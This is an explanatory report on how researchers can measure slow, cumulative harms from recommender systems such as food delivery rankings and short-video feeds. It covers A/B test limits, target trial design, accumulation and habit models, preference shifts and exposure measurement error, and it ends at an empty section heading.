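# Measuring slow, cumulative behavioural harms from deployed AI recommender systems

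## Recommender systems and harms that build up slowly

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. Social networks, online shops, streaming services, map apps and food delivery apps all use them. TikTok says more than one billion people open its app every month. The delivery group DoorDash, which includes the European and Asian service Wolt, had over 56 million monthly users in December 2025, according to *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026).

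Much of the worry about recommender systems concerns gradual effects, such as a little more takeaway food each month, a little less sleep, or a mood that worsens over a year. These effects are hard to measure because each change is small and many other things also affect diet, sleep and mood. Epidemiologists and economists faced a similar difficulty when they studied how shops and restaurants affect what people eat, and the methods they developed also apply to recommenders, though imperfectly.

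### How a recommender works

When someone opens a food delivery app, it collects the restaurants and shops that can deliver to their address at that time, given the distance, opening hours and available couriers. Software then scores each one. At Wolt, one model uses the sequence of the customer's past orders to estimate which store they will order from next. A second model combines that estimate with facts such as the store's rating, the delivery price and the customer's recent clicks, and the app lists the stores from highest score to lowest. None of the inputs that Kurovski and colleagues name concerns nutrition. The app records what it displayed and what the customer clicked and bought, and Wolt retrains its models on those records every day.

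Two details of the retraining are relevant to harm. Wolt's engineers discard sessions that end without a purchase because they consider them noise, so the training data leaves out evenings when a customer looked, closed the app and cooked instead. They also train the second model only on stores that the earlier ranking showed, so its training data leaves out stores that a customer would have liked but never saw.

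A short-video feed works similarly, but faster. TikTok says its system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation and predicts how likely the viewer is to like, share, finish or skip each one, or to watch it for a certain time. It combines those predictions into one score per video and ranks the videos by score. If several top videos are too alike, for instance because they use the same sound, it replaces some of them. Other rules also apply, such as a ban on recommending videos from account holders under 16.

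Viewers mostly watch and swipe. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, point out that other social media services start by asking new users whom they want to follow, while TikTok starts by inferring interests from signals such as viewing time, which leaves users with less explicit control. Retraining can also happen during the day. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), engineers at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, described in *Monolith* a system that learns from user feedback in real time, and named short-video ranking as one business that needs it.

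In both examples, recommendations change behaviour, and the recorded behaviour changes later recommendations, which creates a feedback loop. The systems learn from engagement, which is ambiguous. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on YouTube's short-video feed, note in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a long watch can come from real enjoyment or passive consumption, and a short one can mean dislike or quick satisfaction.

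### Acute harm and slow harm

Slow cumulative harm is damage that builds up from many small exposures, each too small to notice on its own. An exposure is what the system showed a person, and how much of it, over a stated period. If an app's ranking leads a customer to order one more takeaway a fortnight than they otherwise would, they order 26 extra meals a year, none of which is an incident on its own. If a feed keeps someone up ten minutes later each night, they lose about 60 hours of sleep over a year.

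Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, a white paper on regulating platforms, make a related distinction between acute and structural harm. They define acute harm as injury over a short period through a discrete action by one person or system against another person, such as harassment, threats or copyright infringement. Structural harm is injury over time, through exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems, with adverse effects on a defined population. Their examples include discrimination, lost belief in institutions and damage to mental health. Content moderation suits acute harm, since a moderator can look at a post and remove it. It does little about structural harm, which builds up through repeated exposure to items that may each break no rule, such as two hundred videos about dieting.

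The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. Lubin and Gilbert list discrimination as a structural harm, yet an advertising system can discriminate within hours. Slow cumulative harm is the part of structural harm that builds up over time. It happens to individuals, but researchers can usually detect it only in groups. One person's weight gain, for example, has too many possible causes, while a difference in average weight gain between two large, otherwise similar groups has fewer.

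People agree much less about slow harm than about acute harm. The World Happiness Report (2026) separates direct harms to adolescents on social media, such as cyberbullying and contact with sexual predators, from indirect harms that develop gradually, such as anxiety and depression. According to the report, no known researcher disputes that millions of adolescents suffer the direct harms every year. The fiercest scientific argument is about the indirect ones. Part of the reason is surely that a teenager can report a threat but cannot tell whether they would have become depressed without social media.

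### Why ordinary product tests miss slow harm

Companies test their recommenders constantly, usually with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old version or a new one and compare what the users do. Random assignment is the best protection against misleading comparisons, but these tests haven't settled whether recommenders cause harms that build up slowly, because companies designed them to answer a different question.

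Wolt's three tests of its new ranking system, which it rolled out in stages from 2025 into 2026, are typical. The first two tests ran for two weeks each in the ten largest markets, and the third ran for three weeks in every market. In each test, Kurovski and colleagues split all registered users in half. The target measures were the conversion rate, meaning how often a visit turns into an order, and the rate of orders from stores new to the customer. The first version raised orders from new stores by 5.5% and conversion by 0.16%. Two weeks is far too short for a store ranking to have a visible effect on anyone's weight, and counting every order as a success includes orders that customers later regret.

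The other problem is that each test compares one small change with the version just before it. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of such tests at Latin America's largest delivery platform. The company tested five successive versions of one recommender, each against its predecessor, for two to four weeks on 5 to 10% of users. All the measured outcomes were rates of conversion to orders. Across the whole app, the gain at each step was between 0.02% and 0.35%. If diets had also worsened slightly at each step, no single test would have shown it, and none compared the last version with the app as it was before the first. Once a company gives the winning version to everybody, it also loses the comparison group, unless it keeps a universal holdout, a random group of users who don't receive new versions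 for a long time.

Some companies try to measure something better than raw engagement. Chang and colleagues built a model for YouTube Shorts that separates signs of enjoyment from viewing that video length or the viewer's habits would predict anyway. In an A/B test, it raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. But the test lasted 14 days, and Chang and colleagues state in a footnote that the "value" they model is not long-term value to the user.

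Researchers outside the companies cannot change the ranking, so they often ask people to leave a platform for a week or a month and see what improves. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* why this can mislead. An effect that took years to build may not reverse in weeks. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped their lessons for a week, their fluency would hardly change, but this would not show that the lessons had taught them nothing. The first effects of stopping can also mislead. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a short trial would make cigarettes appear to improve mood and help with weight control.

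*How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) proposes that companies add public-interest measures, such as mental health assessments, to the randomised trials they already run for growth, with third-party review. At the time, Lubin and Gilbert knew of no platform that regularly assessed the mental health effects of its products. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies restrict access to the results of their internal tests (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024, *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*).

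### The vocabulary of cause and effect

Whether a recommender caused harm depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people under a stated alternative to the system. For a customer who gained three kilos in a year of using a delivery app, the counterfactual might be their weight after the same year without the app, or with an app that listed restaurants by distance. The two alternatives can give different answers, and nobody can observe either of these weights. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this by its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method for measuring slow harm uses other people, or other times, to stand in for the missing observation.

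The stand-in fails when there is a confounder, which is something that affects both exposure and outcome and so produces a misleading association between them. For example, long working hours can lead people both to order more takeaways and to exercise less, so app users would weigh more than other people even if the app had no effect on weight.

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they look for a quasi-experiment, a study of differences in exposure that they did not assign but that resemble random assignment. If a delivery app reaches one town in March and a similar town a year later, for reasons unrelated to what the residents eat, the second town can serve as a comparison for the first until the app arrives there. One study makes similar use of the arrival of an Indonesian super-app, which bundles many services.

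Such a comparison usually yields an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being able to use something, whether or not one uses it. In the two towns, it is the difference in average weight change between all adults in the first and all adults in the second, including those who never install the app. If one adult in five uses the app and each user gains a kilo because of it, the intention-to-treat effect is only 200 grams. Including non-users dilutes the effect but keeps the comparison fair, because people who choose to use a delivery app may differ from those who don't. Residents did not choose whether the app was available in their town.

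### What a correlation leaves open

*Social inequalities in the use of online food delivery services* (Cummins, Kalbus and colleagues, 2024) used a consumer panel of 1,521 households in London and the north of England. In February 2019, the main food shopper in each household reported how often they had used Just Eat, Deliveroo, Uber Eats or another takeaway app in the past seven days. About 13% had used one. The panel also held self-reported height and weight for 1,245 of the shoppers, which the researchers used to calculate body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). A BMI of 30 or more counts as obesity.

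App users had a relative risk ratio for obesity of 1.84, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 2.82. This measure compares the ratio of obese people to people with a BMI under 25 among users with the same ratio among non-users, so it does not mean that the share of users who were obese was 84% higher. In the raw counts, 54 of the 168 users with a known weight were obese (32%), against 272 of 1,077 non-users (25%). The raw relative risk ratio was about 1.45, and it rose to 1.84 after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, social grade, employment, region and household size. Age is the most likely reason for the rise, since app users were much younger than the rest of the panel and younger people are less often obese.

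The association is fairly strong, and the obvious confounders do not explain it, but it does not show that the apps made anyone heavier. Causation could run the other way, since people who already weigh more may order more because they have larger appetites or find it harder to get to the shops. The survey measured people only once, and the panel recorded weights only once a year, so some of the weights may predate the app use. There may also be confounders that the researchers did not adjust for, such as long hours, illness, a dislike of cooking or a taste for takeaway food. Someone with that taste might have ordered the same food by phone before using the app, in which case the app did not change what they ate.

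Error and chance could also have affected the result. People forget orders or prefer not to admit to them, and many misstate their weight. The wide interval reflects the small number of obese users. The same study found no clear association between online grocery delivery and obesity. An Australian study had found a link between takeaway apps and weight, but earlier British research had not. Cummins and colleagues think differences in place and sample may explain the conflict.

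Even if app use caused the harm, we would not know how much the recommender contributed. The question was about any use of an app, and the "other" category included the apps of single chains such as Domino's, which have no competing restaurants to rank. Any harm could have come entirely from convenience, discounts or the food itself, rather than the order of the list. The figure also describes the apps of early 2019, before the pandemic expanded the trade and long before ranking systems like the one Wolt now runs. It justifies investigating recommenders but is not enough to conclude whether they cause harm.

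### Food research as a model, and its limits

Diet researchers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. No single meal causes diet-related disease. People are exposed several times a day, the disease appears years later, and income, work, genes and exercise all contribute. Businesses largely decide which foods are within reach, what they cost and where they sit on the shelf. The effects add up over time, and Cummins and colleagues cite an estimate that poor diet accounts for about 15% of deaths from non-communicable disease in the UK. Recommender systems share all of these features, including commercial control over what people are offered.

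Lubin and Gilbert use the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics to argue that a society first needs to be able to observe causal connections, in measures it can act on, even before it has a robust explanation of how the harm arises. They also borrow the idea of a risk pool, a defined group such as teenage users, because an average over everyone can hide serious damage to a few.

The comparison is closest for delivery apps, where the end product is food and the outcome can be body weight. It is weaker for video feeds, and in some ways it fails for both. A fried-chicken shop is the same for everyone who walks past, stays in place for years, and is on a map where researchers can find it. Two people on the same sofa see different feeds, and often only the company has a record of either. The feed also changes during a study. Wolt replaced its restaurant ranking three times between 2025 and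 2026, on top of daily retraining, so a ten-year study of "the app" would cover many different systems.

The hardest difference is that a recommender responds to the person it may be harming, whereas a chicken shop does not change location in response to its customers' weight. A viewer who feels low may linger on gloomy videos, which raises the scores of similar videos. Mood and exposure then affect each other. In the takeaway survey, reverse causation was a rival explanation to rule out, but here it is part of how the product works. Lubin and Gilbert describe the worst case, in which declining mental health increases use of the platform, which causes further decline.

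It is easier, though, to run randomised experiments on recommenders than on a high street, where councils don't allocate takeaway licences by lottery to study weight gain. Wolt randomly assigned its customers to rankings three times, and the same method could measure effects on diet if the company ran it for longer and recorded what people ate.

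## Defining the harm, the comparison and the time horizon

The question "Do delivery apps make people gain weight?" is too vague to answer with data because it doesn't specify which people, compared with what, or after how long. Epidemiologists make such questions precise by describing a target trial, the randomised experiment they would run if they could. Hernán and Robins proposed this framework in 2016, according to *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research*. Researchers first write the protocol for this trial, then look for existing data that come close to it.

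### Why the protocol matters

In the protocol, researchers state who can take part, what each group receives, how they assign people to groups, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome they measure and how they compare the groups. Stating these details prevents mistakes that have reversed the results of real studies. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on hormone replacement therapy. In an observational study, women already taking hormones seemed to have a lower risk of heart disease than women who were not, but a later randomised trial found that starting hormones raised the risk. Women whom the treatment harmed early on were less likely to be among the users when the observational study began, so the remaining users looked healthier. When other researchers reanalysed the same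 data, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

A study of delivery apps could go wrong in the same way. People who notice that they are gaining weight may delete the app, so a survey of long-standing customers would miss some of the people it affected most. Researchers can also introduce the error by using later events to define the groups. If "regular users" means people who ordered in each of their first six months, someone who gained five kilos and quit in the third month counts as a non-user. Such errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one bias that came from the researchers' own design.

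Emulating a target trial does not remove confounding in the data. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a 2026 review of how often such studies reproduce the results of real trials, concludes with "cautious optimism", mainly for cases where the data allow a close imitation.

### A specification for a food delivery app

Health researchers already write target trials for exposures that last for years. *Physical activity across midlife and health-related quality of life in Australian women* treats 15 years of meeting exercise guidelines as if it were an assigned treatment. The trial below applies this approach to a delivery app, to test whether personalised ranking makes new customers gain more weight over three years than a list sorted by distance would.

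| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| People | Adults aged 18 to 64 who open an account and have not used any delivery app in the past year; no one who is pregnant |
| Exposure | The company's personalised ranking of restaurants, with its usual updates, whenever the customer opens the app |
| Alternative | The same app, restaurants, prices, fees and discounts, with restaurants listed from nearest to farthest |
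| Assignment | A random draw on the day the account opens, with one result for the whole household |
| Follow-up | Three years from the day of the draw, including people who stop using the app |
| Main outcome | Change in body weight, on scales that the researchers supply, after six months and after one, two and three years |
| Other outcomes | Energy in takeaway food from every source; the customer's own view of their diet, at the start and yearly |
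| Comparison | Average weight change of everyone in one group minus that of everyone in the other |
| Smallest difference that counts as harm | 0.5 kg, fixed before the trial starts |

Everyone in a household gets the same ranking because they share meals, and one person's exposure would otherwise affect another's weight. Takeaway food from every source counts because app orders may only replace phone orders. The exposure includes the company's updates because a frozen version would soon differ from the app that everyone else uses. The comparison is by intention to treat, so it includes everyone in each group, however often they order.

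### Three alternatives to the recommender

The list sorted by distance is only one possible alternative, and another choice would answer a different question.

If the comparison is with having no platform, the effect includes everything the app brings: home delivery, discounts, a wider choice of restaurants and the ranking. A council considering limits on delivery needs this estimate, but it reveals little about the recommender's own effect. The estimate also depends on what else is available, because removing one app may hardly change what people eat if a rival app serves the same streets.

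Comparing personalised and non-personalised orders on the same platform isolates the effect of personalisation. Researchers still have to specify which non-personalised order they use. Sorting by distance favours nearby options, and sorting by popularity favours big chains. A random order favours no one, but few customers would enjoy using it.

The order in which an app lists options can make a considerable difference to what people choose. In early 2022, Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, asked 9,003 British users of delivery platforms to choose a meal in a simulated app with 21 restaurants. When the app listed restaurants and dishes in random order, the average basket contained 1,382 kcal. Putting lower-energy restaurants and dishes first reduced this by 209 kcal (95% interval 168 to 248). Reordering only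 the restaurants reduced it by 161 kcal, and reordering only the dishes by 88 kcal. Participants did not pay for or eat the meals, and because each placed only one order, they could not learn where their favourites were. The trial is good evidence that position affects choice, but it did not test a recommender, because none of the lists was personalised.

The last alternative is the same recommender with a different objective. A delivery company could train its model to predict whether customers will be glad of an order a week later, or give some weight to nutrition. This comparison is the most useful one for deciding how to change a product, and the new objective need not conflict with commercial interests. One of Bianchi and colleagues' lists ranked options by energy per pound spent, which moved lower-calorie but more expensive food to the top. It cut the average basket by 117 kcal and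 raised its price.

The estimated harm can vary widely depending on what the current ranking is compared with. In an invented example, customers would gain an average of 1.5 kg over three years with no app, 2.0 kg with a list sorted by distance, 2.1 kg with the current ranking and 1.7 kg with a ranking that takes nutrition into account. The current ranking then adds 600 grams compared with no app, 100 grams compared with the distance list and 400 grams compared with the nutrition-based ranking. A company could report 100 grams and a campaigner 600 grams, and both would be telling the truth.

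Epidemiologists disagree about how precisely a study must define the alternative. Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of having a BMI of 20 is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction could both produce that BMI and might affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) objects that, under this rule, researchers could no longer treat obesity as a cause. A 2017 reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, defends the demand for precision because losing weight from the waist may have different consequences from losing it from the hips. The demand seems reasonable for recommenders, since a company chose the ranking and can change it. Total screen time is more like BMI, because people can cut it by sleeping more or by working more, and these are unlikely to affect mood in the same way.

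### How small exposures add up

The length of follow-up depends on how the harm accumulates. A simple model treats it as a stock that grows with each exposure and partly decays in between:

S(t) = d·S(t−1) + x

Here S(t) is the accumulated effect in week t, x is the push that the recommender adds each week, and d is the share of last week's effect that remains. In this example, x is 0.002 standard deviations and d is 0.98. If body weight in the group has a standard deviation of 15 kg, the weekly push is 30 grams. Starting from zero, the effect is 0.002 after one week and 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.00396 after two. After n weeks it is x(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d), which gives about 0.011 after six weeks and 0.065 after a year. It approaches x/(1 − d) = 0.1, or 1.5 kg, where the 2% that decays each week equals the weekly push.

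The result is very sensitive to the share carried over:

| Carried over each week | After 6 weeks | After 1 year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 98% | 0.011 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.012 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.104 | No limit |

After six weeks the four cases are almost the same, yet the long-run effect is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%. A short test, even a very large one, mostly measures x. The long-run harm depends just as much on d, which researchers can learn only by following people for longer or by watching the effect fade after the exposure stops.

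Under this model, recruiting new customers would also make the effect easier to measure. At 98%, someone who has used the app for three years has already reached an effect of 0.096 and will gain only another 0.003 in the fourth year, so researchers who tracked existing customers for that year would find almost nothing. Studying a month's break from the app would be little better, since the break would only reduce a long-run effect of 0.1 to 0.092.

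So far the push has been constant, but in a feedback loop it can grow, because a customer who orders more fried chicken is shown more of it. If the push rises each week by 1% of the accumulated effect, the 98% case behaves like the 99% case and the long-run harm doubles. If it rises by 2%, the effect grows without limit in the model, although a real diet would have a limit.

Researchers at Facebook proved a similar result for tastes in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021). They assumed that people drift towards recommendations that already suit them and away from the rest. Without outside intervention, preferences in their model never settle, even when the drift is mild. A small initial liking for one category leads to a growing share of recommendations from it. How far this happens to real users depends on how strongly they drift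 and on other influences on their tastes, which the model leaves out.

Some harms may have a threshold rather than behaving like a decaying stock. Losing ten minutes of sleep might have no effect on a person who sleeps eight hours but a large effect on one who sleeps five and a half. Average exposure would then be a poor guide to harm. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* (2025), a cohort and twin study, compared teenagers above and below a recommended limit of two hours of recreational screen time a day. Those who rose above the limit between the ages of 15 and 18 had more symptoms of anxiety and depression at 18 than those who stayed below it. Those who came down to the limit showed no significant excess. This pattern fits a threshold and a steady rise in risk with every hour equally well, because comparing people above and below a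 limit cannot show whether risk jumps at that point.

The same exposure may also do more damage, or lasting damage, at a sensitive age. If so, follow-up has to begin before that age, and an average over all users could hide the effect. The teenagers who cut back showed no significant difference, which is weak evidence against lasting damage from screens at 15 but doesn't rule out a small effect.

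### Habits that outlast their cause

An exposure can also create a habit that outlasts it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured such a habit in about 2,000 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. For three weeks they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps less than the control group did, by 19 minutes a day over the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the next three.

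Their model of habit has nearly the same form as the stock above, s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)), where x is use of the apps and each step lasts three weeks. They estimated ρ at about 0.30, so about 30% of the habit stock survives each three-week step, compared with 94% in the worked example (98% a week). The habit of opening these apps therefore fades much faster than the example assumes. The reduction in use faded more slowly, from 19 minutes to 12, because people who use the apps less in one period also build up less habit for the next.

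Allcott and colleagues also tested self-control. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Using these results in the model, they estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of daily use in the long run, or 31% of the total. This is roughly double the measured reduction because overuse today strengthens the habit that drives use tomorrow. The long-run figure is a prediction, and one result counts against it. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly.

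These figures cover the apps as a whole, so they do not show how much of the overuse comes from ranking. They also predate much of the growth in short video. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) acknowledge that newer features may have changed both the kind and the amount of addictive use.

### Body weight and its long delay

Body weight responds far more slowly than screen habits. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, built a mathematical model of adult metabolism and found that, after a lasting change in diet, weight takes about a year to move halfway to its new level. A heavier body uses more energy, so a person who starts eating a little more than before gains weight until the extra expenditure matches the extra food. Sacks, who contributed to the research, gives a rule of thumb for overweight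 adults in *An online tool to help achieve your weight loss goal*. A permanent change in intake of 100 kJ (24 kcal) a day eventually changes weight by about a kilogram, half of it in the first year and 95% within three years.

Suppose a delivery app leads a customer to order one more takeaway a fortnight, and each contains 340 kcal more than the meal it replaces. That is an average of 24 extra kcal a day. The customer would gain less than 30 grams during a two-week product test, about half a kilogram in the first year and about a kilogram eventually. The specification therefore includes three years of follow-up.

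Hall and colleagues attribute the average weight gain in the American obesity epidemic to a persistent gap of only about 30 kJ (7 kcal) a day between the energy people took in and the energy they used. But intake had to keep rising to maintain that gap as people grew heavier, and the total increase needed to sustain the added weight was about 0.9 MJ (215 kcal) a day. A recommender that raised someone's intake by 7 kcal a day and never raised it further would cause a gain of about 300 grams, far less than the average gain in the epidemic.

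Researchers can use the rule to convert purchases into an expected change in weight, as *Calories Purchased by Hospital Employees* does for a cafeteria that labelled its food and rearranged its displays. The forecast is unreliable for individuals. *A numerical and analytical evaluation of the consistency of the energy balance model* (2026) finds only a weak and highly variable relation between measured energy imbalance and weight loss, even under tightly controlled conditions. People may also eat less at other meals after a large takeaway. The trial therefore needs to weigh participants as well as record their orders.

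### Who decides that a change is a harm

In the specification, an extra half-kilogram counts as harm. A customer might answer that the food was worth it. That would normally be a strong reply, but it is weaker if the recommender helped create the customer's taste for the food.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, illustrated the problem with simulated users whose tastes shift towards whatever the system can easily satisfy. They compared a recommender that maximises engagement over many steps with one that considers only the next choice. The long-term system had the higher engagement score when choices were judged by the users' tastes at the time (7.49 against 5.71). It scored lower when the same choices were judged by the tastes the users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99), or by those they would have developed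 with random recommendations (−1.09 against 2.01). The long-term system had led the simulated users to items that they would originally have considered worthless.

Carroll and colleagues then trained a version that also had to score well by the other two standards. Engagement fell to 5.28, while the score by original tastes rose to 6.21. All of these results come from a simulation that they designed to reward shifting people's tastes. The results show that user satisfaction does not prove that a system is harmless, but they do not provide an estimate of how often real recommenders shift people's tastes.

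Changing tastes can also move the harm off the platform. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. If its designers assume that tastes are fixed, the best policy is to maximise clicks, however large a penalty for harm they add to the objective, because every click keeps the user away from the harmful items. If tastes instead move towards what people consume, that policy can lead users to seek out harmful items elsewhere. A delivery app could similarly strengthen a taste that customers then satisfy at a chicken shop on the way home.

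Researchers can define harm using health measures such as weight, hours of sleep or a diagnosis of depression. These measures do not depend directly on users' preferences, which a recommender can change, and doctors already have standards for what is dangerous. However, people reasonably trade some health for pleasure, company or convenience, and researchers who count every such trade as harm substitute their own priorities for those of users. Health measures also miss non-medical losses, such as an evening that someone regrets.

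Another approach is to ask what users themselves would choose on reflection. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and on average people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks. They were judging their own behaviour by their own standard, which answers the objection that the measure is paternalistic. But considered judgement can shift along with taste, and someone who has used an app for five years may no longer remember wanting anything else. The method is weakest for adolescents, the group that causes the most concern. Allcott and colleagues note in their 2026 brief that adolescents may not yet have well-formed views about how much social media is good for them.

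Economists have traditionally preferred revealed choice, which means judging what people want by what they do. This method needs no survey, and it treats the fact that billions of people keep coming back as evidence that they value the platforms. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single social media platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users. They estimate that self-control problems cause a loss of about $20 billion across all platforms. The two figures are compatible because the benefit is measured against having no platform, while the loss is measured against having the same platforms without the overuse.

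Revealed choice is a particularly poor guide to slow harm, because people can understand that an effect accumulates and still choose as if it did not. Participants in the 2020 experiment predicted quite accurately that three weeks of using their phones less would reduce their use afterwards. Yet when they knew that payments were coming, they cut their use in advance by only 12% of what the model predicts for people who act on that knowledge. People can also be trapped by each other's choices, and many keep their social media accounts because everyone else has one. The 2026 brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that users report a benefit when they consider their own use alone, but that the total turns negative after counting the cost to people who stay off.

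Engagement, a company's own measure of revealed choice, can rise even when a platform demotes content that people seem to choose. In a test on a large video platform, Bhagat and colleagues lowered the ranking of borderline nudity for people who regularly saw a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2%, although those people had presumably been clicking on such videos.

No single standard is safe to use alone, so the specification uses weight as its main outcome and also records customers' views of their diet, starting before the recommender can influence them. In the group with the distance list, researchers can observe the tastes that similar people develop without personalised ranking, which Carroll and colleagues had to simulate. If customers with the personalised ranking end up a kilogram heavier and just as content, researchers can describe their diet to the other group and ask whether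 its members would want it.

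## Recording what people were shown and what happened to them

When researchers randomly assign rankings, they know which ranking each person received. Most studies of slow harm don't do this, so researchers must infer what each person saw from whatever records they can get. Those records often measure something other than exposure to the recommender.

### Available, recommended, seen and acted on

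Researchers have measured exposure as the number of items available, recommended, seen or chosen, and the measure they use affects what a study can show. Suppose three hundred restaurants on a delivery app deliver to a customer's address. The app ranks them and recommends twelve on the first screen. She scrolls quickly, sees perhaps eight of the names and orders from one.

Keeble, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between online food outlet access and online food delivery service use*, measured how many food outlets were available to people online. In November 2019 they collected the delivery areas of all 33,204 outlets on Just Eat in Britain, then counted how many delivered to the postcode district of each of 3,067 people who had answered a survey on food. The median was 85. People in the quarter with the most outlets (182 to 879) had 71% higher odds of having used a delivery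 service in the past week than people in the quarter with the fewest (0 to 34), after adjusting for age, education, the number of outlets within a mile of home and other factors. They found no association between the number of outlets and body weight.

The study provides evidence about choice but not about ranking, because everyone in a postcode district received the same figure regardless of the order in which the app listed the outlets for them. A typical district has about 24,000 residents.

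Measures of what people acted on have a different weakness. Takeaway orders depend on the customer's tastes as well as on the ranking, so a link between orders and weight cannot show that the ranking caused the orders. The link may exist only because takeaways are fattening.

The share of recommended items that users actually see depends on the product. A short-video app plays its top choice automatically, so viewers see nearly everything it picks, if only for a second. In a long list, many recommended items are too far down for most users to reach.

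### Where the records come from

| Source | What it records best | What it misses | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | What the app displayed and where; clicks, viewing time and orders | Attention, other apps, life offline and usually health | The company; outsiders only with its cooperation or legal backing |
| Donated data | A person's past views, searches and orders | Often the items that the person ignored; people who refuse to donate | Researchers whose participants request their own files |
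| Browser extensions | The page as it appeared, including ignored items | Use of phone apps; people who refuse to install one | Researchers with willing participants |
| Test accounts | What the system recommends to an account with a known history | The attention and reactions of real people | Anyone with the technical skill, though usually against the platform's rules |
| Self-report | Behaviour on every device and offline | Whatever people forget, hide or never noticed | Anyone who can run a survey |

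Platform logs are the best record of what people were shown, but researchers need the raw logs. Wolt's training data, for example, leaves out sessions without a purchase, so its customers would appear to order every time they opened the app.

Outsiders have lost some of their other sources. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Researchers can still scrape public pages (collect them automatically), but these don't show who saw them. Data donation comes closer to recording what individuals saw, but Boutopoulou describes it as fragmented and largely retrospective, because people mostly hand over files about the past. She was the lead author of a British taskforce report that recommends standardising donation and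 eventually making it continuous. Continuous donation would suit research on slow harm better, particularly in a long-running panel of users who also report on their health.

### How error shrinks an estimate

Many studies of social media and mental health ask people how long they spend on their phones. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 results from studies that had both logged and self-reported use (*A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*). The average correlation between the two was 0.38, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Questionnaires about "problematic" use matched the logs even less well.

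Random error of this kind makes a real effect look smaller. Statisticians describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = variance of true exposure / (variance of true exposure + variance of error)

If the errors are random and unrelated to everything else, the slope a study estimates is, on average, the true slope multiplied by the reliability. Suppose each extra hour a day on a video feed raises a score for low mood by 0.10 points. If true use has a variance of 1 and the errors in people's reports have a variance of 1.5, the reliability is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The estimated slope will then be about 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

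The slope shrinks because many people who report five hours actually watch for three or four, and many who report one hour watch for two. Heavy and light users therefore differ less in viewing time than their answers suggest, so their moods differ less too. A larger sample would make the estimate of 0.04 more precise but would not correct it. If researchers collect logs from some participants, they can estimate the reliability of the self-reports and divide the slope by it, which brings 0.04 back to 0.10.

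A correlation of 0.38 could mean more shrinkage than in this example. If the logs were exact and the errors random, the reliability would be the square of the correlation, or about 0.14, and a true slope of 0.10 would appear as 0.014. Neither condition holds fully, because phone logs leave out laptop and television use, and people's errors are not purely random.

Errors in reported use that depend on the outcome can create an apparent effect where there is none. If people in a low mood overestimate their screen time, reported use will be associated with low mood even when the feed is harmless. Taking use from a log and mood from a questionnaire avoids this, because a participant's mood can't distort the log. Errors in measuring a confounder can also create a false effect. If a survey measures income badly, adjusting for income removes only part of the difference between rich and poor, and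 the rest can look like an effect of the app.

The Just Eat study has a milder problem. Keeble and colleagues assigned everyone in a district the same number of outlets, but the true number for each household varies around that figure. This is close to Berkson error, which makes an estimate less precise but does not usually shrink the slope in a simple linear model. Measurement error in availability is therefore not a good explanation for why Keeble and colleagues found no link between availability and weight. Poor data on weight might explain it, because people reported their own weight and 16.9% of the sample had no usable figure.

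Even perfectly logged screen time is a crude measure of exposure to a recommender, since an hour of cookery videos and an hour of videos about extreme dieting count the same.

### What a menu audit measures

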